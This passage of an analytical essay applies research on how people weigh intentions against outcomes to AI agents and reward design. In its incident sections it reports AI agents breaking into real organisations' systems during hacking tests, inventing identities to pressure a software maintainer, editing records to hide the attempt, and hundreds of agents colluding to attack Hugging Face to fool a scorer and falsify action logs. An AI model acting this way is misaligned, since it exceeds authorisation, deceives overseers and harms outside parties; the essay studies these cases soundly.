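The same researchers searched old ethnographies of 146 societies for strict liability, meaning that people answer for the harm they cause whatever they intended. Only 38 societies had enough evidence to classify. Of these, 16 clearly had such norms, mostly for killings; 10 were intermediate, and 12 had none. In one intermediate case, from Albania, two men were examining a revolver, which neither knew was loaded, when it went off and killed one of them. The community held the survivor guilty of murder but let him settle the matter with a payment.

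Barrett and Saxe object that we can't learn much about a whole society's morality from such rules. In parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest brings failed crops and dead children whether or not the couple knew they were related, and innocent people have to share the cost of the ritual that repairs the harm. Yet if someone kills a neighbour's chicken by accident, the same people accept an apology and restitution, and they call a village assembly only if he did it on purpose. Paying for a harm is also different from being to blame for it, as in Susan Wolf's view of the drunk driver.

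Barrett and Saxe conclude that how much intentions matter varies mainly between contexts within a society. Their examples support this better than their statistical argument does. They point out that societies differed greatly in how severely they judged each offence, but severity is different from the weight given to intentions. That weight varied about as much between societies as between offences (estimated variances of 0.26 and 0.25), so a researcher would need to know both the society and the offence to predict how much intentions will matter.

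### Pointing to the middle of the scale

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that the answers were comparable. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016), he noted that Yasawans had judged every story with the same mildness, and suggested that they may have thought it proper to point to the middle of a five-point scale. He also noted that the theft story involved strangers, while nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. Earlier fieldwork, he added, had found villagers more tolerant of stealing from tourist resorts than from each other. Barrett conceded in reply that some or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories, but thought the data were worth having before anyone could explain them.

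In a study published in 2019, Rita McNamara and three colleagues returned to Yasawa and compared indigenous Fijians there with Fijians of Indian descent and with Canadians and Americans. This time they included failed attempts. According to Barrett and Saxe, the Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than the other groups did. They also judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts, the reverse of the usual order, though they still thought the failed attempts somewhat bad. People who chose the middle of the scale for every story would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

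The researchers also prompted some participants to think about the characters' thoughts and others to think about their actions. After the prompt about thoughts, Yasawans gave more weight to intentions, and their judgments changed more than those of the other groups. Curtin and colleagues take this as a sign that Yasawans don't usually have intentions in mind. They argue that a reminder would probably have changed nothing if Yasawans had been noticing intentions and deliberately leaving them out of their judgments. But an experimenter who brings up thoughts may be giving people permission to discuss them, so the result also fits a rule that discussing others' thoughts is impolite.

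### The man who trips

In the accident version of the physical harm story, a man at a crowded party trips, falls forward and hits a seated guest in the face, badly bruising his eye. Nobes and colleagues suggest that Yasawans may condemn the man for not looking where he was going. If so, they care a great deal about his state of mind, specifically his inattention, and their apparent concern with outcomes is really a concern with carelessness. The same explanation could apply to the other accidents, since a careful man would check whose bag he was picking up and what he was putting in the water.

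This reading is compatible with opacity of mind, perhaps more than Nobes and colleagues intended, because people can judge how careful someone was from his behavior. English courts hold a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one, regardless of what the learner was thinking, and a Yasawan could similarly condemn a clumsy guest without speculating about his thoughts. But carelessness doesn't easily explain why insanity was no excuse, because the insane man hit his victim on purpose.

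Neither Barrett's team nor McNamara's varied or measured carelessness, so their results can't settle the matter. A study that could would tell people in each society how careful the man was, and vary this separately from whether anyone got hurt:

| Version of the story | If people judge the outcome | If people judge carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| He watches his step, trips on something hidden and hurts the guest | They condemn him | They excuse him |
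| He isn't looking, trips and hurts the guest | They condemn him | They condemn him |
| He isn't looking, trips and just misses the guest | They excuse him | They condemn him |

The researchers would also need stories about a deliberate blow that lands and one that misses, to measure how much weight the same people give to intention. They should ask participants how careful the man was, and ask one group about badness and another about punishment. Sperber's objection applies here too. The standard of due care at a party in Los Angeles may differ from the one on Yasawa, so someone would have to learn the local standard before writing the stories.

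### Harm and purity

People in a single country may also give intentions different weight for different offences. Young and Saxe (2011), in *When ignorance is no excuse*, asked 241 people recruited online to rate one act each, from 1 (not at all morally wrong) to 7 (very morally wrong). Some acts were harms, either poisoning someone or triggering an allergy. Others were incest, eating dog meat or drinking urine, which psychologists call purity violations.

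| Offence | On purpose | By accident | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 6.68 | 2.05 | 4.63 |
| Incest | 6.03 | 4.24 | 1.79 |
| Taboo food or drink | 6.29 | 5.28 | 1.01 |

People forgave someone who unknowingly slept with a sibling much less than they forgave an accidental poisoner. In later experiments, participants also judged failed attempts at incest less harshly than failed attempts to harm. Young and Saxe found no sign that people thought accidental incest was more upsetting or more intentional than accidental harm.

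In the ten-society study, intent mattered least in the story about forbidden food. This may be weaker evidence for the previous point than it seems, because people in societies with loose kinship ties judged that story leniently anyway. People who see little wrong with eating a food will judge a man about as leniently for eating it on purpose as for eating it by mistake.

Newer experiments have cast doubt on the contrast between harm and purity. Kupfer and colleagues report that intent counts equally for disgusting and harmful acts when researchers match the information about it, even in Iran, where purity is a prominent part of morality. They suspect that earlier researchers confused disgust with moral judgment. People who see a stabbing are horrified even if it was an accident, but they still judge the person with the knife by what he meant to do. Kupfer ran some of the newer experiments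 himself, and the disagreement seems to depend on details of the stories. It is therefore too early to treat purity as a separate kind of morality in which intentions hardly count.

### When it pays to think about minds

Kupfer and colleagues explain this variation by how worthwhile it is to work out what someone intended. Doing so takes effort, can go wrong and may cause offence. It can help people predict whom they can trust, but it is less worthwhile when they can't change partners anyway or when a quick, certain penalty deters harm well enough. On this account, everyone has the same abilities, and circumstances determine how much people use them and how much weight they give to what they find.

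The account helps explain some awkward cases. Turkana cattle raiders in East Africa have dense kinship ties, but when a man deserts a raid, they discuss his motives, such as cowardice, before punishing him. People who may have to raid with him again need to know whether he is a coward. Loyalty can also affect how people weigh intentions. In an American experiment, strong partisans made less allowance for innocent reasons when a wrongdoer belonged to the other party, although they had the same information about both sides.

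Almost any result can be made to fit the cost-benefit account. Its supporters can say that the benefits outweighed the costs when people consider intentions and that the costs were too high when they don't. The claim that punishing accidents serves to teach has much the same weakness. To test the cost-benefit account, researchers would have to measure or change the costs, for instance by making it harder to discover what someone intended, and then predict how judgments will shift.

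### Pooling the answers

Averaging moral judgments from several populations can be misleading, whether the judgments are for a psychology experiment or for use as preference labels. With equal numbers of people from Los Angeles and Yasawa, the gap between judgments of deliberate and accidental wrongs would be about 0.7 standard deviations, which describes neither place. With nine people from Los Angeles for every Yasawan, it would be about 1.2. A researcher could therefore make intentions seem more or less important just by changing the share of people recruited from each place, and collecting more answers in the same proportions wouldn't fix this.

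It is safer to estimate the effect of intention separately for each population and type of offence, and to combine the estimates only after deciding whose judgments should count and how much. That decision is partly moral, so researchers can't make it by statistics alone. Separate estimates still won't show why people answered as they did. Two judges may both condemn the man who tripped, one because the guest was hurt and the other because the man wasn't looking. They will disagree about a man who was looking but still fell and hurt a guest.

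## AI agents whose results and intentions came apart

People may also weigh intentions differently when the agent is a machine. For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo and colleagues compared how people in the United States reacted to stories about something done by a person or by a machine. They concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. According to a later paper, *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), this conclusion rests on more than 80 randomized experiments.

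Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains the researchers' model. People's condemnation of a machine increased almost entirely with the amount of harm, while their condemnation of a person increased with harm multiplied by perceived intention. If people perceive no intention, the product is zero, so they excuse a person for an accident but don't excuse a machine. Hidalgo adds in a City Journal interview, *Man Judging Machine*, that people either think someone acted intentionally or excuse him completely.

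Taken literally, the multiplication doesn't fit the experiments with human agents. It predicts that people won't condemn failed attempts, because no harm happens, but people usually condemn them more than accidents. Participants also blamed Jenny a little for a burn she neither expected nor wanted. The model may work best for stories in which somebody always gets hurt. The contrast between people and machines could still be real. If it is, people will tend to overlook a machine that tries to do harm and fails.

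People may also judge a machine more harshly than a human for doing nothing. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* describes a 2015 experiment by Malle and colleagues involving a runaway trolley. Participants expected a robot to sacrifice one person to save four, and judged a human less severely than a robot for failing to pull the lever.

Many current AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to complete tasks in many steps, write out their reasoning as they work. Someone who reads this reasoning when judging an agent may treat it more like a person. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on what "intention" can mean for something that may have no experiences.

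### What the agent would otherwise have done

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention in terms of the actions an agent could choose, how likely it thought each result was, and each result's utility, a number for how much the agent wanted it. The definition does not refer to consciousness. They assume the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would not have taken the action had the action not affected that outcome.

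By this test, the system that deleted a customer's records because it mistook them for duplicates didn't intend the loss, since it would have done the same even if this couldn't affect whether the customer lost anything. The system that deleted records without permission, in order to hide its error, did intend to destroy them, since it had no reason to act unless they disappeared.

The exact definition has two steps. An agent intends to affect a set of variables O by doing action *a* if O belongs to some set O′ for which

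EU(*a*) ≤ the highest EU(*b*, with O′ fixed as *a* would leave it),

where EU is expected utility and *b* is any of the alternatives under comparison. In other words, once O′ has the values that *a* would give it, some alternative is at least as good as *a*. No smaller set may have this property. The larger set is necessary because an agent can have several sufficient reasons. A man who plants a bomb to kill two people might still plant it if one of them were going to die anyway, so the test has to fix both deaths.

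Under the second step, the agent intends a particular value of O if it intends to affect O, considers that value possible, and expects no other possible value to be better. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but he doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the operation causes it.

Requiring the best possible value causes problems. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that it sounds odd to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize, and suggest "hopes" instead. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a stranger example, an algorithm whose goal is to have a user watch something. The best outcome for the algorithm would be for the user to fall asleep, which it can't influence. The earlier definition wrongly implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only in cases where the user falls asleep. The paper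 proposes that an agent intentionally causes the specific outcomes that gave it a reason to choose its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation).

Whichever definition one uses, whether someone intended an outcome depends on how one describes the case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case in which someone diverts a trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. The person at the lever intended only to hit the man if hitting and killing him are separate variables, but intended his death if they are a single variable. They think the single variable fits someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

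### Blame before the result

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately, from what the agent expected when it acted. They start with how much more likely action *a* made the harm than an alternative *b* would have:

δ = max(0, P(harm if *a*) − P(harm if *b*))

They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more, for example in time, effort or danger:

Degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(0, cost of *b* − cost of *a*)) / N

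N is larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less a high cost excuses the agent. The agent's overall degree is the highest that any alternative gives.

Suppose an AI agent has to deal with a full disk. It can delete an old folder immediately, check the folder against a backup before deleting it, or leave the disk full and report the problem.

| Option | Chance of destroying a customer's only copy | Cost |
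|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 10% | 0 |
| Check first | 1% | 2 |
| Leave the disk full | 0% | 6 |

Let N be 10, and suppose the agent deletes the folder at once. Its degree of blameworthiness is (0.10 − 0.01) × 8/10 = 0.072 relative to checking first, and 0.10 × 4/10 = 0.04 relative to leaving the disk full. The higher figure, 0.072, counts whether or not the folder turns out to contain the customer's only copy. Tom and Chris, the two drunk drivers, would likewise get equal scores.

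Negligence can be measured by using the probabilities an agent should have had instead of the ones it did have. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a doctor this way if he killed a patient because he was too lazy to read the warnings about a medicine. If the AI agent ignored a note saying that the folder probably held the only copy, and should have put the risk at 60%, its degree would rise to (0.60 − 0.01) × 8/10 = 0.472.

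An agent that tries to destroy the records to hide an error, with an expected 95% chance of success, gets a score of 0.95 if leaving them alone would have been no more burdensome. If a missing permission stops the agent, its score doesn't drop. The formula therefore assigns much more blame to this failed attempt than to the honest accident, as most people would.

Although the measure is named for blame, it is closer to the judgments Cushman's participants made about wrongness, because their ratings of blame also depended on who got hurt. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite his experiments and treat what the agent actually caused as a separate question.

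Their formula works less well for groups. Suppose many fishermen overfish and the stock collapses. If each rightly expected the others to overfish whatever he did, his own restraint would have made almost no difference, so the formula assigns him almost no blame. The paper suggests first treating the fishermen as a single agent, which could have prevented the collapse, but leaves open how to divide the blame among them.

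### What Claude took its surroundings to be

In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that versions of its model Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as exercises in which the model has to find a piece of data hidden on another machine. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment, it did have access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found break-ins connected with six of them:

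| Model | What happened | What it concluded about its target | What it did then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It took credentials and gained access to a company's database | Eventually, that it was real | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems | That it was simulated | Continued |
| An internal research model (one run) | It broke into a company's application | At first that it was simulated, later that it was real | Stopped |

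None of the models seems to have intended to harm a real organisation. They were trying to get the hidden data, and would presumably have attacked a simulated target just as readily. How blameworthy they were depends on how likely they thought, or should have thought, it was that the target was real.

Believing it was in a simulation can't excuse what Opus 4.7 did after it recognised that the company was real. In two of its four runs, however, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Its mistake in those runs was about whether it had permission, and a person who made that mistake would be excused only if they had good grounds for thinking that the company had agreed.

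Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It never reconsidered, even when real machines began installing the software. One of these machines belonged to a security company that Mythos 5 didn't know existed, and the model used credentials from the machine to get further into the company's systems.

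Readers of the report can easily think that Mythos 5 should have known better because they already know that the internet was real. Participants who knew about the flood also decided too readily that Ms Russel should have expected it. The prompt had given Mythos 5 a strong reason to believe in the simulation, and Anthropic describes the models' belief as arguably reasonable. But Mythos 5 had considered that the internet might be real and had recognised what would follow, so the charge of carelessness doesn't depend on hindsight alone. Anthropic says that the lengths to which the model went fell short of ideal behaviour.

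Anthropic bases its account on the models' actions and written reasoning. When it disclosed the incidents, it planned to publish one lightly redacted transcript and was discussing an outside review. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (training a model to act as people intend). It warns that the three cases were not a controlled comparison, so the internal model's decision to stop is only weak evidence that newer models behave better.

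### The maintainer who said no

The following month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a failed attempt. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

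In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a publicly used software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases the agent failed only because people were vigilant.

The agent caused no real harm, so there is little to condemn under the rule that Hidalgo and colleagues found for machines, which is to judge by outcome. Judging by intention is harder because it depends on whom the agent thought it was dealing with. If it knew the maintainer was real, it tried to do harm and failed. If it thought he was a character in the exercise, it meant no real harm. AISI says its analysis of what the agent believed gives a mixed picture. In a passage of its technical report quoted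 on Simon Willison's weblog, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The editing doesn't show whether the agent knew it was doing wrong or thought it was outwitting a simulated maintainer, because it would have had the same reason to hide what it had done in either case.

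By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the agent intended to deceive whoever it thought was reading, because the invented identities would have been pointless unless they influenced the maintainer. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, which is right in the sense that nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. But the deception was a means of completing the task, not a side effect like the death of the man on the side track in the ordinary trolley problem.

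In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. This would be a partial excuse if it explained every case, but in some runs agents went beyond their limits even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly.

### Seven hundred agents and a scorer

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, left less doubt about what they knew. They were OpenAI agents taking a hacking test in July 2026. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, found a way to exchange messages. About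 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program scoring their test worked. They didn't need to steal the answers, because within hours of finding each other they had worked out how to produce the answer each task required. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended method. OpenAI had not set up this check. Many of the tasks were impossible by the intended method, so the agents looked for a way to fool the scorer.

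METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 attackers that joined around the busiest hour. Ninety-seven had expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers or building up the group. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. If the classifications are roughly right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the attackers' main reason for attacking.

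The attackers also had less excuse than Claude. In the transcripts that METR checked on this point, agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended, and none concluded that the attack was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. The attackers wanted information rather than damage, and one held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. But they chose to get that information through unauthorised access, so they intended the access.

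Each attacker could make the fishermen's excuse that its own participation made little difference. Suppose the last agent to join thought the attack had a 90% chance of succeeding without it and 90.1% with it. Ignoring costs, its degree of blameworthiness for joining would be 0.001. The group could have left Hugging Face alone, so the group's degree of blameworthiness would be about 0.9. It seems right to judge these agents partly as a group, since they divided up the work and gave each other orders, but that doesn't settle how to judge the last agent to join.

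### Written reasoning as evidence

Nobody can look up a language model's probabilities and utilities, so investigators have to infer them from what the model does and writes. All three organisations had text written by the agents as evidence. METR had the most, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning as they wrote it.

This reasoning is worth taking seriously partly because it was often incriminating. The OpenAI agents wrote that they were exceeding their task and openly discussed how to cheat. They were keen to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified actions, though METR found only small-scale tests of this. Yet they seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning. METR isn't sure why. OpenAI tries to avoid training models on this reasoning, so the agents may have learned that scorers ignore it.

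An agent that thinks nobody will grade its reasoning has less motive to mislead with it, but the evidence that agents thought this comes largely from the reasoning itself. Agents may also leave things out, or write down reasons that didn't produce their behaviour, much as people do when they choose a prison sentence first and explain it afterwards. Mythos 5 argued that the year 2026 proved it was in a simulation. This argument may have led it to publish the software, or it may have been an excuse for something it was going to do anyway. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 "convinced itself" and that Opus 4.7 "rationalized", but nobody can tell from a transcript alone which description fits.

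Many of the transcripts from OpenAI ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so METR left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the attackers. These reviewing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators couldn't rule out that the reviewing agents had misled them on purpose.

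Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected to this, and to OpenAI's power to limit the inquiry and remove material from the report. The investigators stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to them, except where they note it. But outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest.

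Based on the definitions of intention, researchers could test what an agent intended while relying less on its own account. They could change one fact, rerun the agent many times, and see whether it still acts the same way. For example, they could put Mythos 5 in a sealed environment, tell it that it has internet access, and see whether it still tries to publish the software. Anthropic thinks such a prompt might have changed what Claude did, and was discussing giving METR some access to the models involved. METR couldn't run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had deactivated that model after the incident.

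## Rewarding the dice player: what a reward based on results can and cannot express

Suppose an AI agent takes the roller's place in Martin and Cushman's two-dice game, and a developer wants to train it to pick the fair die. The fair die gives an even split two times in three, and the selfish die one time in three. Martin and Cushman's human responders knew which die the roller had picked, yet nearly half of those who could impose fines still took the outcome into account. The developer sees only the final split, so he has to base the reward on that. The odds are Martin and Cushman's, but the reward calculations below come from no published paper.

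### Paying for even splits

An outcome-based reward depends only on the observed result. Say the developer pays +1 for an even split and −2 when the agent keeps everything. The average rewards are:

- Fair die: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0
- Selfish die: 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−2) = −1

The agent gets more reward on average with the fair die, so with enough practice it should learn to pick that die. The developer penalises some good choices and rewards some bad ones, much as Lewis's penal lottery treats equally guilty people differently. But the choice with the better aim still gets more reward on average.

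The exact numbers hardly matter. The gap between the two dice in average reward is always a third of the gap between the two rewards, so any reward that is higher for an even split favours the fair die. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues more generally that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps to express, and that many sets of numbers can express the same preferences.

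The same reasoning works beyond dice. Suppose choice A leads to result o with probability p(o), choice B leads to it with probability q(o), and the developer pays r(o). Then

average reward for A − average reward for B = Σ [p(o) − q(o)] × r(o),

where the sum covers every possible result. If A and B give each result the same probability, every bracket is zero and no reward can separate them. If they differ at all, the developer can set r(o) = p(o) − q(o), which turns the gap into a sum of squares and makes it positive. So a results-only reward can favour A over B exactly when the two choices produce different distributions of results.

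With three or more choices, a reward based on results can't always make a particular one the best. If a third die gives an even split half the time, its average reward always lies midway between those of the other two, so the developer can't make the agent prefer it to both.

The developer also has to know something about the distributions. Suppose a careful surgeon takes the hardest patients and loses 6% of them, while a careless one takes easy patients and loses 2%. A reward for survival favours the careless surgeon unless the developer compares similar patients. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) applies its method for assessing decisions to language models and, for related reasons, warns against scoring them by their outcomes. Outcomes measure the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision-maker has the right incentives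 and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

### Luck, rare harm and poppy seeds

Developers often use preference labels instead of numerical rewards. Suppose a judge sees some rolls of each die, without knowing which die is which, and prefers whichever gave more even splits:

| Rolls of each die | Prefers the fair die | Prefers the selfish die | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% (4/9) | 11% (1/9) | 44% (4/9) |
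| 5 | 79% | 8% | 14% |
| 10 | 91% | 4% | 5% |

With one roll of each die, fewer than half of the labels are right. But right labels outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so a model fitted to many labels will still learn that the fair die is better. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) states the general requirement that people's choices reflect their preferences more often than not.

A rare harm can violate that requirement. Suppose a shortcut saves some time but hurts someone once in 100 uses, while the careful method never does. A judge who compares the results of one use of each will prefer the shortcut 99 times out of 100, because it was quicker and nobody was hurt. More labels of this kind make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

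A numerical reward can do better, because the penalty can reflect how bad the harm is. If the shortcut saves time worth 1 point and has a 1% chance of causing a harm penalized by 200, it earns 1 − 200/100 = −1 on average, while the careful method earns 0. But the agent can learn this only if the harm happens in training. The chance that 50 uses pass without harm is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. In those runs the shortcut earns 50 points, and raising the penalty changes nothing because the agent never incurs it. The developer would need 299 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once.

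More trials reduce both of these problems, but they don't help distinguish Brown, who sprinkles poppy seeds on Smith's salad believing they will kill him, from a friend who sprinkles the same seeds because Smith likes them. In both cases, Smith gets seeds on his salad and stays healthy. Since the two distributions of results are identical, any reward based only on results has the same average for Brown and the friend, however many trials there are.

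A developer might tell Brown and the friend apart by changing the situation. If both learned that poppy seeds can't hurt Smith, Brown would probably stop and the friend would carry on. Their results would then differ, and a reward could favour one over the other. This works only if both believe what they hear, and the reward would still not distinguish between them in the case of the original salad.

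Robotics researchers meet a simpler version of this problem. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a model that computes a robot's reward from camera images. The model can give two situations the same reward because they look identical in the images, even when the difference between them matters to the task. This rarely causes trouble with two cameras, since together they usually show the whole scene, but no camera would show what Brown believes about poppy seeds.

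### Rewards without memory

If the developer can see which die the agent picks, he can ignore the roll and reward the agent for picking the fair one. This is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state (the situation the agent is in) and the action it takes there, not on earlier events. Some versions also depend on the next state. Markov rewards are standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward by trial and error.

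In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked whether a Markov reward can express every task a designer might have in mind. They imagined that Alice has a task for Bob, who will do whatever earns the most reward. Alice may define the task as a set of acceptable policies (rules for what to do in each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Abel and colleagues proved that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

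One of their examples has the same structure as the case of a mother who wants her son to lend his toy to one sister on Saturday and the other on Sunday, in either order. Two schedules are acceptable (Ann then Beth, or Beth then Ann) and two are unacceptable (Ann both days, or Beth both days). Suppose the reward depends only on the day and on who gets the toy. The two acceptable schedules together contain each combination of day and sister exactly once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total reward, so the acceptable schedules can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

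Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A reward that depends only on the robot's location and its current move can't express this task, because whether a move is right depends on the moves before it.

In a further example, two policies differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches, so they always earn the same reward. A designer therefore can't use a Markov reward to penalize an agent for what it would do under a tyranny it never encounters. This is a problem for anyone who agrees with Michael Zimmerman that people are as blameworthy as they would have been in other circumstances.

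Such exceptions also arise in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting there were some sets that no Markov reward could express. The share that a Markov reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also provide efficient algorithms that determine whether a suitable reward exists and find one if it does. However, a task that Alice can express in each of two environments may have no single reward that works in both, so she has to know which environment Bob will be in.

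They also compared one of these designed rewards with an ordinary reward for results. A simulated robot had to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into a fire, and it sometimes slipped sideways. Alice accepted only two very cautious policies, which avoided any move that risked a slip into the fire. With the ordinary reward, which was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the fire, the robot learned policies close to these two but not identical to them. With the designed reward, it learned one of the two exactly.

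In their summary of this work, Abel and Ho overstate the theorem by saying that every finite environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. The 2021 proof shows only that some environments have such a task. The stronger claim is false for an environment with a single state, where Alice can give a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others. The dice game has a single state, so if the developer can see the die, Markov rewards can express any set of acceptable choices in it.

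The 2021 paper proved its theorem with counterexamples but didn't give a general account of which tasks a reward can't express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for three other ways of ranking policies. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling and colleagues asked what conditions someone's preferences must meet for a reward to represent them. According to Abel and Ho, the preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory (the usual theory of rational choice under risk) and a further condition about time.

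The answer also rests on Bowling and colleagues' assumption that people prefer one policy to another because of the outcomes it leads to. They point out that the example with the unreachable state violates this assumption, since Alice prefers one of two policies that lead to identical distributions of outcomes. Setting the example aside for this reason is reasonable if people care only about outcomes. But the assumption also excludes anyone who prefers Smith's friend to Brown even though the outcomes are the same, as most people would.

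### Adding beliefs to the state

The problem with the toy disappears if the state on Sunday includes who had the toy on Saturday. The mother can then reward her son on Sunday for choosing the other sister. More generally, adding the relevant history to the state often lets a Markov reward express a task that depends on history. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the reward machine, a formal device for this that stores only as much of the past as the reward needs. In its example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a marketplace with gold and 1.1 for reaching it with platinum, but nothing if it did the earlier steps in the wrong order.

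A designer could treat beliefs the same way, by having the state record whether the person with the poppy seeds believes they are deadly and penalising sprinkling only if he does. In theory, this is an ordinary Markov reward, and it distinguishes Brown from the friend.

Whoever works out the reward needs to know which state the agent is in. They could see who had the toy on Saturday, but they can't see what Brown believes. Suppose one sprinkler in 1,000 is a would-be poisoner, and the designer would like to give him −100 and everyone else +1. If the designer can't tell them apart, the best option is to give everyone the average, 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−100), or about 0.90. The innocent then lose about a tenth of their reward, and the poisoner gets 0.90 instead of −100.

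Beliefs sometimes leave evidence. If Brown had asked a doctor the day before whether poppy seeds could kill Smith, a judge with a record of Brown's week could tell him apart from the friend. So adding beliefs to the state solves the problem only to the extent that the judge has good evidence of what the agent believed.

### Good decisions or good results

People usually label an agent's behaviour by comparing short segments of it. To learn a reward from these labels, researchers need a theory of what the labels mean. The usual theory is that people prefer the segment that collects more reward, known as partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead that people prefer the segment with the better decisions.

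They illustrate the difference with two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it by the end of the segment, while the other escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far. A judge who goes by partial return therefore prefers the first, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues measure the quality of decisions by regret. For each step, let V\* be the highest average reward the agent can expect from its current state onwards, and let Q\* be what it can expect if it takes the action it actually took and then acts as well as possible. The regret of a segment is

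regret = Σ (V\* − Q\*),

where the sum covers all its steps. Regret is zero if every action was the best available, however things turned out. The probability that a judge prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the regret of segment 2 minus the regret of segment 1. In the theory based on partial return, d is the reward that segment 1 collected minus the reward that segment 2 collected.

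Knox and colleagues did not study dice, but their formulas are easy to apply to the dice game. With rewards of +1 and −2, choosing the fair die has a regret of 0 and choosing the selfish die has a regret of 1, whatever the roll. The probability that a judge prefers the agent that chose the fair die is:

| What happened | Judge goes by partial return | Judge goes by regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fair die gives an even split, selfish die doesn't | 95% | 73% |
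| Both dice give the same result | 50% | 73% |
| Selfish die gives an even split, fair die doesn't | 5% | 73% |

The regret figures are the same in every row because they depend only on the choice of die. But a judge who uses them has to see which die was chosen and know which one is better.

Knox and colleagues proved that labels based on results can fail to identify the better choice even when the judge never makes a mistake. In their example, a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one has equal chances of winning some reward and losing 10. If the win is worth 11, the risky action earns 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If it is worth 9, the risky action earns −0.5 on average and the safe one is better. In both cases, a judge who compares results prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing. Because the labels are identical, collecting more of them cannot show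 which action to take, whereas labels based on regret can.

The proof depends on the judge being perfectly consistent. If judges sometimes pick the worse result, and do so more often when two results are close in value, researchers can use the rate of mistakes to learn something about how much better one result is than another.

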